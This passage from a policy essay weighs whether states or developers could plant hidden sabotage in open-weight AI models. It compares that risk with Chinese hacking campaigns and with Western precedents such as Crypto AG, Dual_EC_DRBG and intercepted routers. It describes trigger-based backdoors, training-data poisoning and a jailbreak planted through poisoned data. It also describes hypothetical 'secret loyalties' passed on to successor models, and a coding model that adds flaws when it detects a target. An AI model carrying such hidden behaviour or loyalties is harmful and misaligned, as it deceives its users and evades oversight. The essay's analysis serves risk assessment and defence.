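The developer also cannot change a copy that someone has already downloaded. A saboteur therefore has to decide during training what harm the model will do, and guess what software and names the victim will be using a year or two later.

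The saboteur also can't call the attack off if relations between the two countries improve, because the planted behavior stays in every copy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that someone who plants a backdoor may believe that keeping the trigger secret gives them control. But if another country's spies found the trigger, they could use it against any copy, including copies in China.

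Published weights also give investigators lasting evidence to examine. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that a scanner could detect some small edits to a model by comparing the edited copy with the original. This check works better against a third party who uploads an altered copy of Qwen than against Qwen's developer, Alibaba, because outsiders have no clean version to compare with Alibaba's own release. The AI security firm HiddenLayer found no country-specific backdoor in a forensic study of DeepSeek's R1, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. But the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research program, points out that no single organization can realistically vet every outside model it uses.

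The publisher does not choose the users either, and many of them are Chinese. CNAS (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model carry out everyday tasks, spread rapidly in China in March 2026, and that millions of people there connected it to Chinese models such as Qwen. The Chinese military has asked for several of the same models. The state could quietly give its army a copy without the sabotage, but ordinary Chinese companies download the same files as everyone else.

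Some of the foreign users are governments that Beijing wants to impress. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model that was Japan's largest at its launch, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organization that will spread Chinese AI abroad. If a trigger went off by accident in a member country's ministry, it could ruin that effort.

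Finally, the planted behavior has to survive users' changes to the model, and the trigger has to reach the model. Companies fine-tune models and compress them, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Either change may weaken the behavior. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats backdoors that survive fine-tuning on clean data as a separate threat. But a saboteur cannot test thousands of private versions to see which ones still have the planted behavior.

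Suppose a state wants to compromise one particular electricity company. Say there is a 20 percent chance that the company uses the sabotaged model, a 50 percent chance that the planted behavior survives the company's changes, a 20 percent chance that the trigger reaches the model, and a 25 percent chance that nobody catches the harmful output. If each figure holds once the earlier steps have succeeded, the plan has a 1 in 200 chance of working. These numbers are invented, but any plan with four uncertain steps will tend to fail against a single target. A saboteur who will accept any victim has better prospects, since the plan would succeed against about 50 of 10,000 companies with the same odds.

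### What Chinese hackers can already do

Network intrusion lets a state choose its victims. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon. The American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt essential services, such as energy and water, in a crisis or war.

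Volt Typhoon studies an organization's network and staff before it breaks in. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours to avoid setting off security alerts. It kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case, its hackers reached a control system and could have moved on to another.

Volt Typhoon kept hacking after it was publicly exposed. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported in October that the group had used a new relay network to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said the victims included Energy Department facilities. The relays were often hijacked home routers, which the hackers used for a single session and then restored to their original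 state, according to *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Help Net Security, 2026). In several cases the hackers also erased or altered the victims' logs. A developer cannot erase its traces like this after publishing a model.

Another Chinese operation, Salt Typhoon, shows how precisely a state can spy by breaking into networks. Its hackers break into the large routers that carry telephone and internet traffic, and CISA says they often alter the routers' built-in software to stay hidden. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reports that the operation has reached more than 80 countries. The stolen data can help Chinese intelligence track particular people's communications and movements, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). An open-weight model could hardly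 provide that, because its publisher doesn't know who is running it.

Private contractors give the state some deniability. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026) traced QTFY to a company in Nanjing that did business with units of the Ministry of State Security. The group bought and sold hacking tools on a freelance market. In May 2024 it took data from more than 300 organizations, and that September it used previously unknown flaws against three Energy Department laboratories. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* says QTFY had been active for more than eight years when American officials seized three of its web domains. Officials eventually identified the company, but losing three domains is a small penalty compared with what a scandal that turned the world's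 buyers against Chinese AI would be.

Intrusion also fails fairly often. QTFY failed to break into the networks of the US Senate and a hospital system in March 2026, and of an election system in June.

### Comparing the means

The table below compares planted behavior in open weights with four other means of sabotage. The entries are rough judgments and, except for network intrusion, assume that the company behind the product cooperates with the state. Agent software is the program around a model that gives it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results.

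| Means | Targeting | Control after release | Deniability | Risk of discovery | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Poor, unless a trigger selects the victims | None | Good while the flaw looks like a mistake | Low in any one test, but lasts as long as copies exist | Low |
| Network intrusion | Precise | High until defenders notice | Fair; contractors and hijacked routers hide the source for a time | Moderate; hackers can erase traces | Continuing work on each target |
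| Hosted service | Precise, if the provider knows the customer | Complete | Fair; the customer has no copy of the model to examine | Low if only a few answers change | Low |
| Software updates | Good; a program can check where it is running | High, through the next update | Fair; harmful code can resemble a bug | Moderate; analysts can study the program | Low |
| Agent software | Good; it sees the user's files and tasks | High if it updates itself | Fair; harmful code can resemble a bug | Moderate; analysts can study the program | Low |

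A developer willing to help the state could do so more effectively through its hosted service than through its published weights. It could give a customer a bad answer one day and a good one the next, and the customer would have no model file to send to a laboratory for testing. Fedasiuk adds that several American developers build DeepSeek or Qwen into their products by sending requests to servers in China, so some people use the service without having chosen it. For sabotage, the main advantage of open weights is that they reach cautious organizations that refuse the hosted service but feel safe running the model themselves.

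Agent software and updates are also more dependable for sabotage than a model, because an ordinary program does the same thing each time it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes this point about agents' add-on packages, which offer a reliable way to run code on the user's machine. Volt Typhoon has achieved something close to a malicious update without a vendor's help. Its hackers broke into the systems that companies use to manage their networks and devices, then used those systems' own functions to control machines and transfer files.

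### When a model's output becomes an action

The argument that open weights make a poor weapon was stronger when models only produced text for people to read. Companies now let models write code and run it on company machines, which Interconnects considered a more immediate worry than bad text. With network access, such a model could also send information back to its developer.

Open-weight models can now also do damage. In The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security firm Irregular reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. It moved through computer networks and coordinated operations on several machines. The result suggests that a planted instruction would no longer need a skilled human to carry it out, though it is not evidence of sabotage, because the testers asked GLM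 to carry out the attacks.

The agent software still limits what a sabotaged model can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a model cannot erase data that this software gives it no way to reach. A company that has its model draft invoices in a closed folder faces less risk than one that gives it an administrator's password.

Some uses are sensitive even without such permissions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It chose GLM partly because American models kept refusing to handle the attack code. Nobody has suggested that GLM misled the investigators, but a model sabotaged to overlook one group's intrusions could do harm in such work by omitting evidence.

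### Can a trigger choose the victims?

A publisher can't control who uses an open-weight model, but a trigger can partly control who is harmed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding model that adds security flaws only when it detects signs that it is working on American software. Most Chinese users would then be safe. A state that already has hackers might still want such a model, because hackers have to work on each network separately, while a popular coding model could weaken software across a whole economy.

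In this scenario, though, Chinese intelligence breaks into a leading AI company and poisons the model that American programmers already use. Chinese AI firms gain customers when the company discovers the sabotage, whereas they would have lost customers if the poisoned model had been Qwen. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also warns that China could sabotage American models during development. That would be harder than asking a Chinese developer for help, but the model would have no Chinese label to put buyers off.

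Broad triggers are also imprecise. Chinese programmers write software for American customers and reuse American code, so a trigger based on signs of American software would sometimes activate for users in China. A narrower trigger, such as one company's name, would spare more Chinese users but reach fewer targets.

### Deniability and cost

Deliberate flaws in code a model writes can pass for ordinary mistakes, especially if they stay within the normal error rate of AI-written code, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. A hacker caught inside a power company's network has no such innocent explanation.

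A developer could also blame outsiders for a backdoor. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The text gave R1 a hidden weakness that let users get around its safeguards. If investigators found a backdoor in a later DeepSeek model, the company could plausibly say that an outsider had put it there.

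With the developer's help, planting a hidden behavior in a model might take only a few hundred documents and a few engineers' time. Because this is so little effort, an agency could keep the behavior in reserve, to use once in a war if its hackers had lost their access. It would matter little for a single attack that nobody could update the model afterwards. But if someone discovered the behavior in peacetime, China would probably lose more than it had put into planting it.

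### Where the comparison reassures least

A state that has better methods has less reason to sabotage an open-weight model, so any particular model is less likely to contain planted behavior. It is unclear how much less likely, because a state can use several methods at once, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether its agencies see a sabotaged model as a poor substitute for hacking or a useful addition to it.

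How much another method of sabotage adds depends on how well the state's other methods work. If hackers already have an 80 percent chance of disrupting the electricity company, adding the plan that works one time in 200 raises the chance to 80.1 percent. If the company has cut its control network off from the internet, the hackers' chance might be only 2 percent. If the company also lets a downloaded model run code on that network unattended, the plan's odds might rise to 1 in 20. Using both methods would then give the state about a 7 percent chance, more than three times the hackers' chance alone.

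The comparison with a state's other means of sabotage is therefore least reassuring for models with broad permissions on isolated, well-defended networks, because hackers struggle to enter those networks but the owner installs the model there. It is also less reassuring for coding models that many companies share, since a state that wanted widespread disruption wouldn't need to choose its victims. It is much more reassuring for a bank whose self-hosted model summarizes annual reports and has no access to other systems.

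## Have the United States and its allies compelled or hidden access in technology?

Western governments have done several things that buyers fear China might do. American agencies have secretly owned a maker of cipher machines, promoted a security standard with an apparent backdoor, tampered with exported routers and run a phone company. Britain and Australia have laws that let officials order a company to change its product, a power that China's National Intelligence Law does not mention.

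### Crypto AG

Before strong encryption was available in ordinary software, governments protected their messages with machines that scrambled text. Many bought them from Crypto AG, a company near Zug, Switzerland, that sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. None of these customers knew that the CIA and West German intelligence owned the company. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in February 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history and a parallel German account. The Daily Herald also ran the Post's article, under the title *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

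The arrangement began as a limit on sales. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, in return for compensation. The tampering came later, in 1967, when Crypto released an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had designed. In June 1970 the CIA and its German counterpart, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million and had a Liechtenstein law firm hide their names.

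This kind of machine generates a long stream of apparently random characters and combines it with the message. In the rigged models, the stream repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Crypto sold secure versions to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. According to the German account, the flaws had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error if anyone found them. A saboteur would want a flaw in a language model to have the same two properties. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto's machines.

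Keeping the secret from Crypto's own engineers took constant work. One of them, Peter Frutiger, fixed the flaws in Syria's machines, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the company had to sell 50 machines containing it to banks instead of governments. The agencies then recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, to devise subtler flaws and to use his reputation to quiet the research department. Several engineers suspected the truth, but none could prove it.

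Customers had suspicions too. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, and he spoke to journalists after his release. The Baltimore Sun exposed part of the NSA's role in 1995. At least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. This only weakly supports the idea that a scandal would ruin a saboteur's business, although the customers had only suspicions. The BND decided the risk was too great and sold its share to the CIA, which became sole owner on June 30, 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The CIA kept the company until 2018.

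A Swiss parliamentary committee's report, *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2020), confirmed that the CIA history was authentic. The committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993 and had used the flaws itself, but had told no defense minister until 2019. It also concluded that Switzerland should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because the country can inspect a product and influence its design only if a domestic company makes it.

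That is an official argument for judging technology by its origin, but it soon emerged that a domestic supplier had not been safe either. In November 2020 the broadcaster SRF revealed that Omnisec, another Swiss company, had sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The committee's stronger point was about inspection, which is easier with a domestic supplier but not guaranteed.

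### A security standard with a hidden key

Encryption software needs random numbers to create its keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can reconstruct the keys and read the messages. In the early 2000s the NSA developed a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and by 2007 NIST had made it an official American standard.

The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, which computers can do quickly. Finding that number from the original point and the result would take existing computers far too long.

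The generator holds a secret number *n* and uses two published points, *P* and *Q*. It outputs most of the digits of the first coordinate of *n* × *Q*, then replaces *n* with the first coordinate of *n* × *P*.

Suppose the person who chose the points knew a number *k* such that *P* = *k* × *Q*. The generator holds back only 16 binary digits of each coordinate, so an eavesdropper who sees the output can recover *n* × *Q* by trying about 65,000 possibilities. Multiplying that point by *k* gives

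*k* × (*n* × *Q*) = *n* × (*k* × *Q*) = *n* × *P*.

The eavesdropper now has the next secret number and can predict everything the generator will produce, while the output still looks random to anyone without *k*. The standard didn't explain how the NSA had picked its points, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agency had kept a number like *k*.

Some members of a standards committee knew by January 2005 that a backdoor was possible, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A few more notes on NSA random number* (2013). The researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out publicly in 2007. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden effectively confirmed the backdoor in 2013, and NIST then withdrew the standard, according to Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*. Because the formula was public, experts could show that a backdoor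 was possible, but until the leak they could only suspect that the NSA held the key.

The warning also failed to protect many users. The American security company RSA had made the generator the default in BSAFE, its toolkit for software developers. It kept that default until NIST recalled the standard in September 2013, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy center. In December, Reuters cited two people familiar with an RSA contract who said the company had received $10 million under it to set this default, in a report carried by Lincoln Daily News.

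In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied having a secret contract to use a generator that it knew to be flawed. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. That denial does not rule out a contract for a generator that RSA believed to be sound. If so, the NSA got a flaw into RSA's product without the company's knowing cooperation.

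Someone later turned a similar flaw against customers of Juniper Networks, an American company that disclosed in December 2015 that its firewalls contained unauthorized code. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own *Q*, which an intruder replaced in 2012. Anyone who knew the secret number matching the new *Q* could decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper had meant to run the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but researchers led by Stephen Checkoway showed that a programming error had disabled this protection. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers working for the Chinese government.

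Because the design of Dual_EC_DRBG already allowed for a key, the intruder only had to change one number and didn't need the NSA's key. The design therefore put American customers at risk, as well as the foreigners whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

### Intercepted routers and the FBI's phones

The NSA has also altered products after they left the factory. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from June 2010 that describes how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to targets abroad. They took the equipment to a secret workshop, installed devices or software that contacted the NSA, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed workers opening a Cisco carton. Cisco said it had not known about the interceptions, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later shipped some equipment to decoy addresses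 to make interception harder.

The number of shipments the NSA intercepted and the date it started are not publicly known. Interception let the agency choose each target because every box had a delivery address. Nobody can single out one customer this way with an altered copy of an open-weight model if the customer checks that the file matches the published one. A customer who skips the check could receive an altered copy from an intermediary in any country.

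The ANOM phones were a police operation targeting criminals. In 2018, the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, which sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers, and an informant then offered the bureau control of a new product. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police arranged for each ANOM phone to send them a readable copy of every message. Criminals recommended the phones to one another, and about 12,000 devices spread to more than 100 countries. Police ended the operation in June 2021 after collecting about 27 million messages, and announced more than 800 arrests.

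The operation ran for less than three years, and few people will object to spying on drug traffickers. The traffickers had every reason to be careful, but they trusted the product because people they knew were using it. Popularity can make an open-weight model seem safe in the same way.

### What American law can require

None of these four operations is known to have depended on a law that forced an unwilling company to help. But the United States has such laws, the most disputed being Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008, it has let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the program's rules each year. Companies must also provide the "assistance" needed for this collection. That term is as vague as its Chinese counterpart, but the American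 statute ties it to acquiring communications.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, because Congress could not agree on a renewal, but collection continued. The court's annual authorization stays in force after the law expires, and companies still have to comply (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The current orders run until March 17, 2027 (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The administration wanted a renewal before January, when a Democratic Congress would probably demand stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

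The surveillance court can rule against the government without the public learning of it. In 2026 the press reported on an unpublished ruling that criticized agencies for searching Americans' messages without recording the searches. The Homeland Security News Wire opinion piece *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* accuses the government of breaking the law by keeping the ruling secret.

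The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control for criminal investigations, even if they store it in another country. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's challenge to a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The act does not require companies to be able to decrypt the data.

Section 702 and the CLOUD Act mostly concern data that a company already holds, so they matter to users of hosted models but hardly at all to people who run the weights themselves. The closest public American attempt to compel a change to a product came in February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and challenged the order in court. The FBI withdrew its demand in March after it found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government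 can compel a company to write such software.

### British and Australian orders to change a product

British law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can use a technical capability notice to order a company to build and maintain a means of supplying data when officials present a warrant. The company usually may not reveal that it has received a notice.

In January 2025 the Home Office served such a notice on Apple, which offered optional iCloud encryption that Apple itself could not unlock. The order required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable" and covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. That account comes from a tribunal document based on assumed facts, because the government would not confirm the notice. The order did not allow bulk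 surveillance, and officials would still have needed a warrant for their targets.

The press reported the order within weeks. In February Apple stopped offering the encryption in Britain, and in March it challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent court. The government asked to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused in April, Silicon UK reported in *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*.

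Britain dropped the worldwide demand after American objections, then issued a second notice limited to British users. Apple filed a new challenge in the summer of 2026, according to Singh in *Apple vs UK Government*. In November, in a separate case that the privacy group Liberty brought for two British citizens, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice, rejecting the argument that confirming it would damage national security. The ruling did not cancel the notice, and British users still can't turn on the stronger encryption. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

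Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 is the most explicit about what a company may have to do. The forms of help it lists include removing electronic protection, installing software, modifying a service and concealing that any of this has happened. But the act forbids orders that would build a "systemic weakness" into a product's electronic protection, defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced selectively on a particular person's devices does not count.

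It is unclear how that limit would apply to an open-weight model. Everyone downloads the same file, so any planted behavior reaches every user, which seems systemic, but a trigger that responded only to one suspect's name could be called selective. The ban might not apply at all to insecure code that a model writes, because such code isn't part of the model's own electronic protection. No Australian court is known to have considered the question.

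The table compares these powers with China's.

| Law | What officials can require | Secrecy | Judicial review | Has a company openly fought an order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | "Support, assistance or cooperation," which the law does not define | Yes; leaks can lead to detention or prosecution | The law provides complaints to other authorities but mentions no court | No known case |
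| United States: Section 702 | Foreigners' communications and help in collecting them | Yes | A secret court approves the rules and can hear a company's challenge | Yahoo fought an order under a 2007 forerunner and lost; its name stayed secret until 2013 |
| United States: CLOUD Act | Data under a company's control, in any country | A court can forbid the company to tell the customer | Yes, in ordinary courts | Microsoft fought the warrant that prompted the act |
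| Britain: technical capability notice | A lasting means of access, including removal of encryption where practicable | Yes | A judicial commissioner approves the notice; a tribunal hears challenges | Apple, since 2025 |
| Australia: technical capability notice | A new means of access, but no "systemic weakness" | Yes; disclosure can bring up to five years in prison | No judge approves it first; courts can review it later | No known case |

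British and Australian officials have clearer authority to order a change to a product than Chinese officials do, so the wording of these laws does not make China look unusually dangerous. The larger difference is in the last two columns. Apple challenged the British government before an independent tribunal, which twice rejected the government's arguments for secrecy, and Apple kept selling phones in Britain. No Chinese company is known to have challenged an order from the security services in a similar way.

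### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The United States has also shown that it can cut off access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. The company had to stop all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed, and disabled both models for its customers (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

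The government acted after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for the general public. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5," in a statement quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

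The episode matters to buyers who worry about dependence, but it has no bearing on sabotage, since nobody alleged that the government had altered either model. A German company that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model without warning, while a competitor running Qwen on its own machines would have been unaffected. The competitor would have been equally safe with downloaded weights from an American developer, since no government can recall those either.

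### How much the precedents change the comparison

The United States has weakened technology that foreigners trust, so the risk is not limited to China and other rivals of the West. American operations targeted allies as well as enemies. Crypto's rigged machines went to Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO, and the Germans were surprised by how readily the Americans spied on allies.

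The precedents show that a capable intelligence service will sometimes take a chance to hide access in technology, which is a reason to worry about China's services too. However, they do not show that an American model is as likely as a Chinese one to contain planted behavior. The purpose of the four hidden operations was to read messages, so they are weaker evidence about sabotage meant to cause damage.

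Counting known cases would also be misleading, because American secrets may be more likely to come out. Suppose an American operation has a 50 percent chance of becoming public and a Chinese one has 10 percent. If China had run eight, there would be a 43 percent chance that all of them were still secret. The long American record comes partly from leaks, lawsuits and a free press, which are protections that buyers of American products should value.

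Those protections were slow, though. The press fully exposed the Crypto operation 53 years after the company's first NSA-designed machine. Six years passed between the public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG and the Snowden documents, and about four between the NSA's memo on intercepted routers and the memo's publication. Courts uncovered none of these cases. Leaks and outside researchers exposed most of them, and the FBI revealed ANOM itself.

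Courts help a company that knows about a demand and wants to refuse it, as Apple did. They didn't help Cisco, which said it didn't know the NSA was opening its shipments, or the customers of Crypto, which intelligence agencies owned. The right to sue is a good reason to think American companies are safer from compelled assistance, but it does less to prevent hidden access, because a state can buy, pay or deceive a company instead of making a demand that it could challenge in court.

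How much a model's American origin should reassure a buyer also depends on who the buyer is. An electricity company in Ohio has little reason to expect the NSA to sabotage its software and more reason to fear Chinese intelligence. The choice between an American and a Chinese model is much less clear for a ministry in Jakarta, whose government was among Crypto AG's largest customers in 1981.

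## Could an American or European developer plant hidden behavior too?

Intelligence agencies were behind most of the hidden access that Western governments are known to have arranged. AI developers could act without them, because any company that trains a model can also hide something in it. This leads to a symmetry argument against judging models by nationality:

1. Every developer that trains a leading model has the technical means to plant hidden behavior in it.
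2. Users of American and European open weights usually cannot inspect the training data either.
3. Nationality therefore does not separate developers who could do this from developers who could not.

Both premises are well supported. Some of the best evidence for the first comes from the American company Anthropic, whose researchers planted hidden behavior in test models and found that it survived safety training. On the second, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 4 and the French company Mistral's Large 3 in the same class as Alibaba's Qwen 3, because all three come with weights but without training data. Western developers have an ordinary reason to withhold the data. It often includes copyrighted or personal material scraped from the internet, and publishing it would help people sue.

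The conclusion follows, but it is only about who could plant hidden behavior. A buyer wants to know who is likely to, which also depends on motive, opportunity, and accountability. Two developers who are equally able to sabotage a model can still pose different risks if they differ in any of these.

### Who might do it

A developer's own leaders have the most access to its models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes "secret loyalties," in which an AI system appears to serve its users and the law but secretly advances the interests of one person or a small group. In the paper's main example, a chief executive who has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems tells those systems to build the loyalty into the next model. That model helps train its successors, which inherit the loyalty, until an army or government installs one of them. Officials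 or foreign spies could do the same, but the paper treats leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk.

This argument applies to developers in San Francisco as much as to those in Hangzhou. But it is a forecast, and it depends on AI systems doing most of the research with few people watching. Today, a chief executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would need engineers to build it, and any of them could reveal it. Publishing that model's weights would also be an odd choice, because the company would give up the control it keeps over a hosted model.

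A single employee has less authority than a chief executive but may still be able to change the training data. Whether anyone would notice depends on the developer's internal controls. American employees can speak to the press more safely than Chinese ones, but that helps little if nobody else knows about the sabotage. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit an employee of an American company.

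An outsider could plant hidden behavior without joining the company, by putting poisoned documents on the public internet, where developers in every country collect text. A few hundred documents may be enough. Zingg and colleagues point out that this possibility also makes it hard to prove that a developer was to blame. Spies could also break into the company, as Chinese intelligence does in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario.

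The last possible source of hidden behavior is the developer's own government. American agencies have secretly owned or deceived companies before, but American companies that know about a government demand can challenge it in court, which Chinese companies apparently can't do.

Nationality therefore makes a clear difference to only one of these four dangers, the one from the developer's own government. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an American electricity company estimates that leaders, employees and outsiders together create a 2 in 10,000 chance of planted behavior that would harm it, whichever developer it chooses. It estimates that the developer's own government adds 10 in 10,000 for a Chinese model and 1 in 10,000 for an American one. The totals are 12 and 3 in 10,000. The company has good reason to prefer the American model,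 but two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from leaders, employees and outsiders.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

The closest public examples of an employee secretly changing an American model involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The changes were to its system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the instruction without permission, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require review of changes to them, and monitor Grok's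 answers around the clock.

The trouble in July came from xAI's own changes. New instructions encouraged Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and said a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. That month, users also noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI said this was unintended, and it instructed the model to reach its own conclusions.

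The February instruction comes closest to a secret loyalty because it protected the company's owner from criticism. But a saboteur would want a behavior that almost nobody notices, whereas users learned of this instruction by asking Grok, and people noticed the South African claims within hours. The instructions were also separate from the weights, so they would not have affected a company running a downloaded copy of an xAI model with its own system prompt.

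The episodes are better evidence about internal controls. If xAI's account is right, employees changed what millions of people read twice in about three months, and no one stopped them. Secretly altering training data takes more skill than editing a few sentences, but a developer that fails to review such edits may not catch altered training data either.

### The order on ideological neutrality

The American government has also tried to influence what developers train into their models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma." A vendor that loses a contract under the order for failing to comply may have to pay to remove its model.

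Like China's content rules, the order's federal purchasing requirements could affect weights that people download in Brazil if a developer trains one compliant model for everyone. Because the order uses one side's views as its example of bias, a developer might also train its model to favor the other side, just to be safe.

But the order applies to federal purchases, so an American developer can ignore it and still sell to everyone else, while China's rules apply to services for the general public. The order is also public, and it discourages concealment. It forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing information such as their system prompts. Any slant that resulted from the order would be a political problem rather than planted behavior.

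### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon treated an American developer as a possible saboteur. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

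The Pentagon explained its fear in a memo dated March 2. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the military would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party," which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors." He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

Anthropic answered that once the military has a copy of Claude, the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before use. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update.

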